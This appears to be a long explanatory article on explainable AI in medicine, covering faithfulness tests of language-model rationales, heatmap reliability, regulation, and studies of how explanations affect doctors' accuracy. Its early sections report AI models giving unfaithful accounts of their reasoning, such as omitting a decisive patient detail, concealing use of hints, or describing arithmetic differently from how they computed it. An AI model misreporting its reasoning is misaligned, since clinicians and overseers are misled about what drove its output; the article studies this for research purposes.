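In one case, Claude was asked about the long-term management of a 19-year-old woman who had collapsed at cheerleading practice with low blood pressure and a slow pulse. She insisted she was fat and refused fluids and meals. The fact that she was alert and oriented on arrival affected Claude's answer most (an effect of 0.32), but none of its explanations mentioned it. Nearly all of them cited her vital signs (0.07) and her refusal of treatment (0.10). A doctor reading the explanation would have found nothing wrong with it, but would have been mistaken about which change in the patient would alter the advice.

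A model's diagnosis may depend on details that should not affect it. *Demographic prompt cues shift clinical recommendations in multimodal large language models* reports an experiment that added demographic details to prompts about dental X-rays. The diagnosis changed in 3.2% of 7,050 comparisons for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 7.4% for GPT-5.4 and 14.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Some of these changes may be random variation. But if a patient's background does affect the diagnosis, a rationale that lists only the dental findings will omit that influence.

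### Changing the reasoning itself

Researchers can also keep the case the same and change the model's written reasoning. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes earlier experiments that cut the reasoning short, inserted mistakes or paraphrased it. If the model gives the same answer despite these changes, the answer probably didn't depend much on the text. *Position, Not Provenance* (2026) adapts this method to medical images by changing one important detail in the model's own reasoning, such as replacing "left" with "right", so that someone relying only on the text would give a different answer.

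Another design tests whether a model still uses the image after writing its rationale. In *A Rationale-Conditioned Image-Contrast Audit of OCT Dependence in Vision-Language Models*, researchers keep the rationale that a model wrote about an eye scan but replace the scan with a plain grey picture. If the final answer hardly changes, the scan adds little once the model has the rationale. The scan may still have shaped the rationale, so the test can't measure everything it contributed.

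The best evidence that models use the reasoning they write comes from *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (2026), which is not about medicine. The researchers gave a small model, Qwen3-4B, multi-step questions. They altered the numbers inside the model that represented one of its written steps and predicted how the final answer should change if the model relied on that step. The prediction was right in 78% of 851 tests, while altering random positions changed the answer only 9 to 13% of the time. A smaller model relied on its steps less as the questions got longer.

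This result and the hint experiments are consistent if the role of the reasoning depends on the task. A model needs to write down and use an intermediate result when it has to work one out, but it can write the reasoning afterwards if it recognises the answer at once or finds it in a hint. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, likewise argue that unfaithful reasoning is most likely when a model already favours an answer. A typical exam case may rely more on recognition, and a long work-up with conflicting results more on calculation, but nobody has yet shown this for medical cases.

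Barez and colleagues describe how researchers at Anthropic traced the calculations inside Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. The model combined a rough estimate with something like a memorised table. When the researchers asked how it had got the answer, it described adding the digits and carrying the one, which is how schools teach addition.

Barez and colleagues also review hint experiments by Chen and colleagues (2025), in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. Other researchers object that such tests exaggerate the problem, because a rationale can omit a hint and still describe real reasoning. Barez and colleagues accept this caution but think any notable amount of unfaithfulness is dangerous.

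Many models now write private reasoning before their visible answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) compared the two in open models that had received hints. The reasoning and the answer diverged over the hint in 39% to 72% of cases, depending on the type of hint. A doctor who sees only the final explanation may therefore miss information in the private reasoning.

Medical researchers often assume that a model's written reasoning shows how it reached its answer. Barez and colleagues used GPT-4o to classify 1,000 recent papers on step-by-step reasoning. Of the 35 medical papers, 14 made this assumption. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) calls faithfulness the clearest gap in how researchers assess models' clinical reasoning.

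### Heatmaps that survive scrambling

The usual test of a heatmap is to scramble the model. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo and colleagues (2018) gradually replaced the learned numbers in an image classifier with random ones. The scrambled network could no longer recognise anything, so a heatmap of what it had learned should have changed completely. Grad-CAM's heatmaps did change, but those from some other methods looked much the same because they mainly traced the edges in the picture.

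Arun and colleagues (2021) tested eight heatmap methods for medical X-rays with this check and several others, and every method failed at least one. *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* (2026) notes that the heatmaps in that study also reproduced poorly from one type of network to another. It also cites Saporta and colleagues (2022), who found that all seven methods they tested were significantly worse than radiologists at locating disease on chest X-rays. A heatmap that misses the disease may still be faithful, because it should highlight whatever the network relied on, even if that was a label in the corner of the film.

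### When explanation methods disagree

Developers can apply several explanation methods to the same diagnosis. Besides Grad-CAM and SHAP, they often use LIME, which repeatedly hides random parts of the input and fits a simple formula to the model's resulting outputs. If all three methods identified the parts of the input that influenced the diagnosis, they should highlight roughly the same parts.

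*Explainable Deep Learning for Malaria Parasite Detection and Species Differentiation* (2026) used blood samples to compare Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP, three methods that map which parts of an image influenced a model's diagnosis. The overlap between two maps, measured as the area both highlight divided by the area either highlights, averaged 0.58, where 1 means the maps are identical. For one parasite it was only 0.29. Grad-CAM highlighted a staining flaw at the edge of the image, LIME highlighted the parasite, and SHAP spread its weight over the whole image. A doctor who saw only the LIME map would have been reassured, even though the Grad-CAM map would have given them reason to suspect a mistake.

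*Explainability Through Human-Centric Design for XAI in Lung Cancer Detection* (2025) found that the methods also agreed poorly on chest X-rays and often missed the areas that experts had marked. *A Comparative Explainability Framework for DeBERTa-v3 in Zero-Shot Medical Abstract Classification* (2026) compared five methods of identifying the words that led a model to classify a medical abstract as it did. SHAP and LIME, one of the closest pairs, had an average agreement of 0.31 out of 1. In one example, no word appeared on all five lists. Agreement was higher when the model was more confident, so disagreement between methods may be a useful warning even if no single explanation is reliable.

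Two explanation methods can disagree without either being wrong, because they measure different things. SHAP compares the patient with an average patient, while Grad-CAM measures how the score would respond to a slight change. But the doctor usually sees only one picture, chosen by the developer, with no sign that another method would have produced a different one.

Similar answers can also have different explanations. *Trusting Right Predictions for Wrong Reasons* (2026) used LIME on three lung cancer models. Agreement between their probabilities was above 0.99, but overlap between their explanations was below 0.26. Either the models used different features of the scans or LIME is unstable, and the comparison can't show which. LIME consistently linked the models' wrong answers to areas outside the lungs, which is useful for an engineer to know.

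### The same test applied to people

Psychologists ran experiments of this kind on people long before language models existed. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson describe asking 52 shoppers to pick the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. Shoppers picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but none gave position as a reason, and nearly all denied that it had influenced them when asked directly. In another experiment, students who had memorised the words "ocean" and "moon" were more likely to name Tide when asked for a detergent. They explained that Tide was the best-known brand, or that their mothers used it.

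Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often don't observe the causes of their choices. Instead, people infer a plausible cause from common knowledge about such choices, and outsiders who only hear about the situation tend to suggest the same one. Claude's account of how it added numbers is similar, since it gave the method most people would expect.

In a 2005 study of what they called choice blindness, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women and asked which face was more attractive. In some trials, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give them the photograph they had rejected and asked why they had chosen it. Participants detected no more than about a quarter of the swaps. In the other cases, they justified a choice they had not made, sometimes citing details that only the rejected face had, such as earrings. The researchers later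 repeated the experiment with jam and tea in a supermarket, and shoppers noticed fewer than a third of the swaps.

Despite these results, people may sometimes know their reasons. The choices had little consequence, and a doctor would surely notice more often if someone swapped a diagnosis of appendicitis for one of kidney stones. Smith and Miller (1978) objected that the effect of position on the shoppers could be seen only by comparing many people, so no individual could have been expected to notice it. Ericsson and Simon (1980) argued that people can report accurately on what they are attending to if they speak while they work. Explanations given afterwards are much less dependable.

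#### Doctors' stated and inferred weights

If a researcher asked a doctor about the same patient 50 times with one fact removed, the doctor would remember the patient, so judgement analysis uses many different cases instead.

1. Write dozens of short cases in which the findings vary.
2. Have a doctor judge each one.
3. Fit a formula that predicts the judgements from the findings. The weight of each finding shows how much it affected this doctor.
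4. Ask the doctor how much each finding mattered, and compare the answers with the fitted weights.

*Using the method of judgement analysis to address variations* (Hancock, Mason and Murphy, 2012) applied the first three steps of judgement analysis to eight hospital doctors, who each judged 45 cases of possible heart failure. This identified which factors influenced the doctors' decisions. In *Judgement analysis of case severity and future risk of disability*, formulas for Irish GPs explained an average of 78% of the variation in their judgements of back pain severity and 71% of the variation in their predictions of disability.

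Studies comparing doctors' stated policies with their actual decisions have found that the two differ. Kirwan and colleagues (1986) titled their paper *Inability of Rheumatologists to Describe Their True Policies for Assessing Rheumatoid Arthritis*. Evans and colleagues (1995) compared British GPs' stated policies for prescribing cholesterol-lowering drugs with the policies inferred from their decisions about imaginary patients. The GPs said they considered more factors than their decisions reflected.

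*Do physician outcome judgments and judgment biases contribute to inappropriate use* points out that a formula fitted to a doctor's judgements can predict them accurately without showing what the doctor was thinking. A finding that matters only in rare combinations may get almost no weight in the formula, so the doctors may really have used some of the extra factors they named.

A doctor's spoken rationale gives colleagues findings to check, shows whether the doctor knows the relevant medicine, and may reveal a mistake when someone questions it. But it can't establish that those findings produced the diagnosis, or rule out the influence of tiredness, the patient's manner or the last case the doctor saw. A language model's rationale has much the same uses and limits, but researchers can rerun a model, unlike a doctor, thousands of times to find out what influenced it.

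### Should explanations be required?

If doctors can't fully explain their decisions, it may seem unfair to demand more from software. The philosopher Alex John London argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019) that careful testing of a system's accuracy matters more than an account of how it works. In his view, medicine has always relied on treatments that work for unknown reasons. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked. Plausible mechanisms can also mislead. In the 1980s, doctors gave heart attack survivors drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats, which predict sudden death. A trial then found that the drugs more than doubled the death rate.

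Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) argue in *The False Hope of Current Approaches to Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* that when a heatmap highlights part of an image, doctors tend to assume the model found what they would have looked for there. The heatmap can therefore increase their trust without giving them grounds for it. The researchers think explanations can help find faults during development, but they recommend thorough testing on new patients to protect people.

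*Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (Zerilli et al., 2019) describes a double standard in which people demand more detailed explanations from algorithms than from other people. They accept a judge's or doctor's reasons in terms of goals and beliefs, without asking for an account of their neurons. Zerilli and colleagues think algorithms should have to explain their decisions in the same terms, but not have to give a full account of their internal workings.

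The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin accepts much of the criticism of explanations. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), she argues that a separate explanation must sometimes be wrong about the model, since one that was always right would amount to the model itself. She concludes that developers should instead build models that people can read directly. She contends that these models are often as accurate as opaque ones when the data are meaningful measurements, such as age and blood pressure.

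*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana and colleagues, 2015) gives the best-known example in favour of readable models. In the 1990s, researchers trained several models to predict which patients with pneumonia would die. A readable one had learned that asthma lowers the risk. This was true in the records, because hospitals often sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where they did well. A hospital that used the prediction to send such patients home would have endangered them. Testing on more records from the same hospitals would not have exposed the problem, because those patients had received intensive care too. The most accurate model, a neural network, had an AUROC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for a simple readable formula. The researchers decided against using the network because they couldn't see what else it had learned. Caruana and colleagues later built a readable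 model that was about as accurate as the best opaque ones.

Those who agree with London can reply that the fault lay in testing on old records, and that a trial in which the model guided care would have exposed it. That is true, but the trial might have harmed some patients first. A stronger reply is that readable models are hardest to build for images and free text. A rule that allowed only readable models would exclude the language models that found the right diagnosis far more often than generalists on the hard *NEJM* cases. The rule would harm patients whose disease a readable model missed.

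Reasons also matter after a decision. A patient refused a treatment needs to know why to contest the refusal, and a hospital investigating an error needs to know whether the data, the software or the doctor caused it. *Ethical Considerations on Artificial Intelligence, Health and Health Care* recommends "what if" explanations, which give the smallest realistic change in the patient that would alter the output, such as "with a kidney test result 10% better, the system would have recommended surgery". Anyone with access to the system can easily check whether such an explanation is true by entering the changed result.

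Defenders of explanations also respond to the charge of a double standard, giving two reasons to examine software more closely than doctors. First, colleagues can question a doctor, and a regulator can withdraw the doctor's licence. Second, different doctors make different mistakes, while a fault in a widely used system affects every hospital that uses the system.

The faithfulness experiments weaken the case for requiring a system to give written reasons, because a language model can meet that requirement with a convincing text that omits what decided the answer. The experiments don't weaken the case for readable models, or for requiring developers to test which factors change a system's output.

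### What the law asks

American law does not require all diagnostic software to explain itself. It exempts some software from regulation as a medical device if, among other things, clinicians can check the basis of its recommendations. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) set out its current interpretation on 29 January 2026 in guidance that is not legally binding, the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). The software has to meet four conditions:

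- It doesn't analyse medical images, or signals such as an electrocardiogram.
- It works with medical information about a patient, or other medical information such as guidelines.
- It supports or makes recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
- It enables the professional to "independently review the basis" of the recommendations, so as not to rely primarily on them.

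For the fourth condition, the FDA recommends a plain-language description of the inputs, the method, the data behind it and the results of clinical tests. The output should also include relevant facts about the patient and point out missing or unexpected data. Software for urgent decisions can't meet this condition, because the professional is unlikely to have time to review anything. A program that ranks possible diagnoses from symptoms, vital signs and laboratory values can qualify. The FDA also does not intend to enforce the device rules for such a program when it gives only one diagnosis because the alternatives are highly improbable, if it meets the other conditions.

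Software that fails a condition is still legal, but the FDA regulates it as a device. A program that reads X-rays fails one, so it is a device however good its explanations are. Under the guidance, professionals should understand how the software's logic applied to their patient, which they could not do if the rationale omitted a decisive factor. But the guidance suggests only a usability test for explanations, which would not detect such an omission.

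The European Union's AI Act classifies most diagnostic software as high-risk because it is a medical device that an outside body must assess. Article 13 requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for users to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions for use must cover accuracy and, where applicable, the system's ability to provide information that helps explain its output. Under Article 14, the people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware that they may rely on it too much, and override it. Neither article requires a faithful explanation of each diagnosis.

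Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to a "clear and meaningful" explanation of an AI system's role in certain decisions that seriously affect them, but only for uses listed in Annex III. These include emergency patient triage. Diagnostic software is generally high-risk under a different part of the Act, so patients usually don't have this right when the decision is a diagnosis.

The requirements for high-risk medical devices do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, postponed them to 2 August 2028. The date for Annex III systems is 2 December 2027. The amendment also allows the European Commission to limit specific requirements, including those in Articles 13 and 14, where the law on medical devices already gives equal protection. The Commission has until August 2027 to say where this applies.

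MedTech Europe's *AI Act deal lands* (2026) records that the industry wanted device law to be the only route for medical technology but did not get it. That could still change, because a separate Commission proposal would make device law the main framework for medical AI, according to Taylor Wessing's *AI enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* (2026).

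## What happens when doctors are shown explanations

The FDA's guidance and the EU's AI Act are both based on the assumption that professionals who can partly see how a system reached its output will be better at catching its mistakes. Researchers have tested whether explanations help by showing doctors right and wrong advice, with and without reasons, and measuring the effect on their diagnoses.

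### What doctors say they want

Teach and Shortliffe (1981), in *An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes*, asked 146 physicians what a computer program that gives medical advice should be able to do. The physicians rated 15 requirements from −2 to +2, and a negative average meant they considered the requirement unimportant.

| Requirement | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Explain its diagnostic and treatment decisions | 1.42 |
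| Be available at any time and place | 1.14 |
| Show an understanding of its own medical knowledge | 0.99 |
| Simulate physicians' thought processes | 0.64 |
| Never make an error in treatment planning | −0.25 |
| Never make an incorrect diagnosis | −0.45 |
| Become the standard for acceptable practice | −0.80 |

The physicians rated explanation highest of the 15 demands and never making a wrong diagnosis second lowest. They seem to have been willing to use a fallible program if it gave reasons, which makes sense if they expected to recognise bad ones. But 46% of them had no experience with computers, so many were rating a kind of program they had never used. More than half had also signed up for a course on medical computing, although their demands were similar to those of the other physicians.

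Clinicians still say they want explanations. In interviews for *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, heart specialists and other cardiovascular staff strongly supported charts of SHAP values, which show how much each finding raised or lowered a prediction. Some interviewees did not know what a SHAP value was. The systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a survey in which 97 clinicians rated Grad-CAM heatmaps highly for being understandable and trustworthy.

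People can like a chart without being able to interpret it, so these ratings don't show whether explanations improve decisions. *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, by Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, cites a study by Nagendran and colleagues that found no correlation between how useful doctors said explanations were and how much the explanations influenced them.

### Heatmaps and biased advice

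A diagnostic model can learn a false shortcut from its training data, as the pneumonia model did with asthma. e-HAIL's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* gives another example. If doctors have often missed heart failure in women, a model trained on their records may learn that being female lowers the risk.

Jabbour and colleagues (2023) tested whether heatmaps help clinicians notice that a model is biased. They recruited 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. In this vignette study, described in The Hospitalist, participants assessed written cases instead of treating patients. Each participant reviewed nine cases of acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, laboratory results and chest X-rays, and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (a long-term lung disease)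 was a cause.

Participants judged the first two cases without a model's predictions, and 73.0% of these baseline judgements were right. The next six cases came with predictions, three from an ordinary model and three from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased. The researchers randomly assigned 226 participants to see a heatmap with each prediction and 231 to see only the prediction. The last case came with advice from an imaginary colleague.

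| Change from baseline, in percentage points | Prediction only | Prediction with heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The biased model lowered participants' accuracy much more than the ordinary one raised it, mainly because they diagnosed more diseases that the patients didn't have. Heatmaps reduced this loss by only about 2 points, which could be due to chance (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). The interval doesn't rule out a benefit of several points, but even 7 points would have offset only part of the loss.

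The biased model's heatmaps highlighted parts of the X-ray unrelated to the disease, so the researchers expected participants to notice and distrust the prediction. Sarah Jabbour told The Hospitalist that "surprisingly" they did not. A heatmap from a real faulty model could be harder to judge, because it might cover both the diseased area and an irrelevant mark beside it.

One possible reason is that many participants didn't know how to interpret a heatmap. They were ward clinicians rather than radiologists, and The Hospitalist notes that other clinicians might have understood the explanations better. The participants were also younger than average and answered an online survey. The model was biased in half of their AI-assisted cases, so the experiment shows what can happen with a bad system but doesn't measure how often it happens in hospitals.

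### More confidence without more accuracy

Explanations may also add little when nobody has tampered with the model. The systematic review describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain MRI scans three times. They were right 82.5% of the time without AI, 87.7% with a model's prediction, and 88.5% when they also saw a heatmap. The gain from the prediction was significant, but the further gain from the heatmap was not. This was one of only eight studies (15.7%) that the review rated as having a low risk of bias.

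In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, a system gave its reasons in words and marked the relevant regions of the image. Dermatologists were more confident in their diagnoses and trusted the system more than when they used AI that gave no explanation. The review *From algorithm performance to clinical value in AI-assisted skin cancer diagnostics* describes a reader study in which explanations raised clinicians' confidence but not their accuracy.

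Extra confidence helps a doctor who has been too hesitant, but not one who is already overconfident, as the internists in Meyer's study were.

### Step-by-step explanations and ranked lists

In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026), Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues compared three ways a language model can present the same advice. They tested these on 101 American radiologists, who had an average of 13.6 years' experience. Each radiologist diagnosed the same 20 patients, which gave 2,020 assessments. The cases came from a *New England Journal of Medicine* picture quiz, and each consisted of a description of about 55 words and at least one CT or MRI scan. The radiologists typed in their diagnosis instead of choosing from the quiz's options.

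The researchers randomly assigned the radiologists to four groups. One group had no help from a language model. The other three saw advice from OpenAI's GPT-4 in one of these formats:

- a single diagnosis with little or no explanation
- a differential diagnosis of five diseases, ranked by likelihood, with a short argument for or against each
- a single diagnosis with a step-by-step explanation, known as chain-of-thought in the research literature

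The researchers left GPT-4's errors in.

| Format | GPT-4 right | Change in radiologists' accuracy compared with no help (95% interval) | Radiologists gave GPT-4's wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single diagnosis | 75% | +5.0 points (−1.8 to 11.8) | 25–31% |
| Ranked list | 65% first, 80% in the top five | +2.5 points (−4.0 to 9.0) | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step | 80% | +12.2 points (5.3 to 19.2) | 30% |

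Only the step-by-step explanation made radiologists significantly more accurate than those without help. It was also significantly better than the single diagnosis, by 7.2 points, and the ranked list, by 9.7. Among specialists on cases from their own field, the step-by-step explanation added 13 points and the list added 4, which was not significant. The radiologists still rated all three formats as about equally helpful.

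#### Why a list may mislead

The last column of the table matters for any system that returns a ranked list, because such a list is meant to keep doctors open to more than one diagnosis. When the first entry was wrong, radiologists gave that diagnosis in 63% of assessments where GPT-4's explanation was correct and 80% where the explanation was also wrong. In three of the 20 cases, the correct diagnosis was further down the list, where it could help only radiologists who seriously considered the lower entries.

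Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five diagnoses looks complete, so doctors choose from it instead of thinking of a sixth. They compare this to experiments on fault trees, which are branching diagrams of the possible causes of a failure. People shown such a diagram tend to overlook causes that it leaves out. A radiologist who doubts a single suggested diagnosis must think of an alternative, because there is no list to choose from.

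One of the cases shows how this could happen. A 59-year-old woman had a painful right eye that had been blind for years. Scans showed a mass in the eye socket and many more in the liver. She had uveal melanoma, a cancer that starts inside the eye, and it had spread. GPT-4's step-by-step answer correctly named a melanoma of the eye, but its list of diagnoses left melanoma out. The list put metastatic carcinoma, a different type of cancer, first, followed by a lymphoma, an inflammatory condition, a sarcoma and sarcoidosis. The arguments against the lower four made it look as if a thorough search had led to the first.

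#### Whether the explanation made the difference

The experiment is hard to interpret mainly because changing the format of GPT-4's answer also changed its diagnosis. Its main diagnosis was right in 16 of the 20 cases with the step-by-step format, 15 with the single diagnosis and 13 with the list. Radiologists who saw step-by-step explanations therefore also saw more accurate diagnoses.

Spitzer and colleagues tried to separate the effect of the explanation format from the effect of GPT-4's accuracy in two ways, with conflicting results. In a statistical model that adjusted for whether GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were correct, step-by-step explanations kept their advantage, with odds of a correct answer about 1.7 times as high as with the single diagnosis and 2.8 times as high as with the list. But the advantage disappeared when the researchers kept only the cases where GPT-4 was right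 in every format or wrong in every format. On those cases, accuracy was about 94% with step-by-step explanations, 96% with the list, 90% with the single diagnosis and 78% without help. With accuracy this high in all three formats, even a real advantage would have been hard to detect. The selection also removed the cases where GPT-4 was right in some formats and wrong in others.

The researchers' account of why step-by-step explanations work is also open to doubt. They think that radiologists checked the reasoning and so could tell good advice from bad. If so, radiologists should have accepted a diagnosis less often when the reasoning was faulty. Yet when GPT-4's diagnosis was right, radiologists in the step-by-step group gave the same diagnosis in 91% of assessments if the explanation was correct and 94% if it was not. When the diagnosis was wrong, they gave it less often than radiologists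 shown the list, but about as often as those shown an answer with hardly any explanation. These comparisons involve different cases, and only four of the step-by-step diagnoses were wrong, so they can't settle the question.

GPT-4 alone was still more accurate than any group of radiologists, so radiologists with step-by-step explanations lost more accuracy by rejecting its correct diagnoses than they gained by correcting its wrong ones. Much stronger models have since replaced GPT-4. Spitzer and colleagues think ranked lists may suit more accurate models, since doctors who follow the first entry would be wrong less often.

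### Lay people and doctors

A reader's ability to judge an explanation should depend on what they already know. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this with 623 lay people and 153 primary care doctors in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*. *Nature Medicine* published a version of the study in August 2026.

The lay people decided whether each photograph of skin showed a melanoma or a harmless mole. The doctors had the harder task of typing in the three most likely diagnoses for photographs of many different skin diseases. Everyone saw 12 images. The model was right on 10 of the 12 images each lay person saw and on about 79% of the doctors' images.

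Participants saw the model's prediction with one of four additions: its confidence figure, a Grad-CAM heatmap, similar images that had the same diagnosis, or a written explanation. GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that can interpret images, wrote the explanations to support predictions made by a separate image classifier.

#### Lay people

Advice raised lay people's accuracy from 69.7% to 75.8%, but wrong advice did more damage per image than right advice did good.

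| Change in lay people's accuracy, in percentage points | Model right | Model wrong | All images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heatmap | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Explanations that helped more when the model was right also hurt more when it was wrong, as one would expect if they simply made people more willing to follow the advice. Written explanations did best overall only because the model was right five times as often as it was wrong.

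In one case, the classifier labelled an unusual but harmless mole as a melanoma. The written explanation was that "the shape of one half does not match the other half". Asymmetry is a warning sign of melanoma and the mole did look irregular, so a lay person had no obvious reason to object. Xu and colleagues found few invented signs in the explanations. More often, GPT-4V applied a real criterion to a feature that was unclear or only partly present. Zewe writes in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that lay people found vague or generic explanations more convincing.

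#### Doctors

Without help, the doctors' first diagnosis was right for only 11.5% of images. Advice raised this by 21.5 points, and wrong advice made almost no difference with any of the four kinds of explanation. The doctors gained most from the bare prediction with its confidence figure (about 26 points) and least from the written explanation (about 18). Zewe reports that they performed best without an explanation, but the difference was not significant in the preprint or, according to DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026), in the published version.

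Xu and colleagues conclude that medical knowledge protected the doctors from wrong advice, but the doctors' low starting accuracy could also explain the result. Wrong advice reduces accuracy only when it changes an answer that would have been right, and the doctors' unaided answers were right about one time in nine. A doctor who replaced their own wrong diagnosis with the model's wrong diagnosis had been misled, but their score stayed the same. The lay people started at almost 70%, so wrong advice could lower their accuracy much further.

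The researchers also gave the doctors' task to 320 medical students, who relied on the model more than the doctors did, whether it was right or wrong. This is better evidence for the effect of expertise because the task was the same. But part of the comparison uses a doubtful measure. Xu and colleagues call participants "deferential" if they were right only on images where the model was right. Someone who knows little dermatology will often meet that definition without deferring to the model, because they can't diagnose the images it got wrong on their own. For the same reason, it isn't surprising that "deferential" participants had lower accuracy before they saw any advice.

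The doctors may also have resisted bad advice because they were generally reluctant to take advice. After they saw the predictions of a model that was right for 79% of images, their first diagnosis was right for about 33%. Many seem to have added the model's diagnosis lower on their list, since their three diagnoses included the right disease about 60% of the time, up from 16%.

Written explanations did have one advantage, which was that doctors' confidence matched their accuracy more closely. The correlation between the two was 0.49 with a written explanation and 0.08 without AI. A doctor who finds an explanation weak may follow the advice less confidently or look for another opinion, and accuracy scores don't measure either response.

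### Whether the advice comes first

Xu and colleagues also varied when participants saw the model's advice. Half made their own diagnosis first, then saw the advice and could change their answer. The other half saw the advice with the image from the start, then reconsidered their answer with the advice hidden, so that both groups made two decisions.

Showing the advice first made no significant difference to final accuracy among lay people or doctors. It had more effect on the share of participants who met the definition of deferential. That share rose by an average of 8 percentage points among lay people, which could be due to chance, and by 19 points among doctors who saw written explanations. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* presents this as the weak point in doctors' resistance to errors. Xu and colleagues recommend that doctors commit to a diagnosis before they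 see the system's. The recommendation is plausible, but it relies on the doubtful measure of deference, not on a difference in final accuracy.

Spitzer and colleagues cite research that favours the opposite order. Suggestions improved doctors' accuracy when given before the doctor had formed a hypothesis, but had little effect afterwards. Both findings are consistent with early advice having more influence. Whether that influence is good depends on how often the advice is right and how often the doctor would have been right without it.

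*Calibrating Reliance* illustrates the drawback of giving advice late. More than 300 medical professionals judged cases such as knee scans, spinal X-rays and heart tracings, and then saw a system's opinion. Their accuracy rose by only 2 percentage points. They relied on the advice appropriately much less than half the time, and their more common mistake was ignoring correct advice.

### Marks that a doctor can check

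Some explanations point to the evidence itself. In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, physicians received X-rays with a suggested diagnosis. Some suggestions came with a mark on the image, and the researchers labelled each suggestion as coming from either an AI system or a human radiologist. The physicians were most accurate when the advice was marked on the image and labelled as AI, and they rated advice labelled as AI higher in quality than advice labelled as human. The physicians who benefited were not specialists in reading X-rays.

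All the advice in that experiment was correct. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* has the same limitation. Its participants judged possible strep infections more accurately when they saw explanations. But when all the advice is correct, anything that makes people follow it more often will look like an improvement, including a confident tone.

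*Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging* (Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial in which some of the advice was wrong. The 125 participants were radiologists, other physicians and medical trainees from ten countries. Each reviewed 50 head CT scans for bleeding inside the skull in three separate sessions, one without advice, one with a prediction, and one with a prediction plus annotations on the scan. *The Lancet Digital Health* published the trial in October 2026. *Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans* (Yesil, 2026) reports that 50 of the participants were radiologists and that the advice was right in 80% of cases.

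Participants sometimes followed the system's advice when it was wrong (overreliance) and sometimes rejected it when it was right (underreliance). Underreliance did more harm, and participants were more prone to it when they felt very uncertain. Annotations reduced underreliance and improved diagnosis, especially on difficult scans that showed bleeding. The odds of a correct diagnosis were 1.84 times as high with correct, annotated advice as with no advice (95% interval 1.49 to 2.28). That figure includes the effect of the advice itself, so the annotation alone must have contributed less. Participants didn't read the scans significantly faster, possibly because they took time to check the marked areas.

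The underreliance finding depends partly on the study's design. With 80% of the advice correct, participants had four times as many chances to reject good advice as to accept bad advice. If the system had been right only half the time, overreliance might have done more damage.

A doctor can check an annotation that marks bleeding on a brain scan by looking for blood at that spot. This could be an important difference from the heatmaps in Jabbour's experiment, whose red patches can't be checked that way.

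### Why the results conflict

The experiments seem to disagree about whether explanations help. Much of the disagreement could come from how often the advice was wrong. Xu's results for lay people show how large this effect can be. Compared with the bare prediction, a written explanation added 4.8 points when the model was right and cost 6.5 when it was wrong. If the model is right in a share *a* of cases, the explanation's net effect in percentage points is

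$$4.8a - 6.5(1-a)$$

| Share of advice that is right | Net effect of the written explanation |
|---|---|
| 100% | +4.8 points |
| 83% (as in the experiment) | +2.9 points |
| 58% | 0 |
| 50% | −0.9 points |

This assumes that people react to each piece of advice the same way however reliable the model is, which is unlikely to be exactly true. Still, the same explanation could look helpful in a study with only correct advice, as in the X-ray and strep experiments, and harmful in one with many errors.

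The kind of error also matters, because a doctor can catch a wrong diagnosis if it conflicts with something they know or can see. GPT-4 sometimes named a disease that didn't fit the scan, and the radiologists rejected most of its wrong answers when they were shown only one diagnosis. Jabbour's biased model made errors about common diseases that often look alike in a patient who is struggling to breathe, so its wrong advice would often have been plausible.

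Jabbour's clinicians lost 11 points while Xu's doctors lost almost none, more likely because of their different starting points than their expertise. Jabbour's clinicians were right 73% of the time without help, so they had many correct answers to lose. The answer format may also have contributed, because Jabbour's clinicians judged three named diseases and a small change of mind could turn a right answer into a wrong one, whereas Xu's doctors could name any skin disease. Differences in expertise could explain why lay people followed bad advice more than doctors did in Xu's study, but not why the two studies' clinicians differed.

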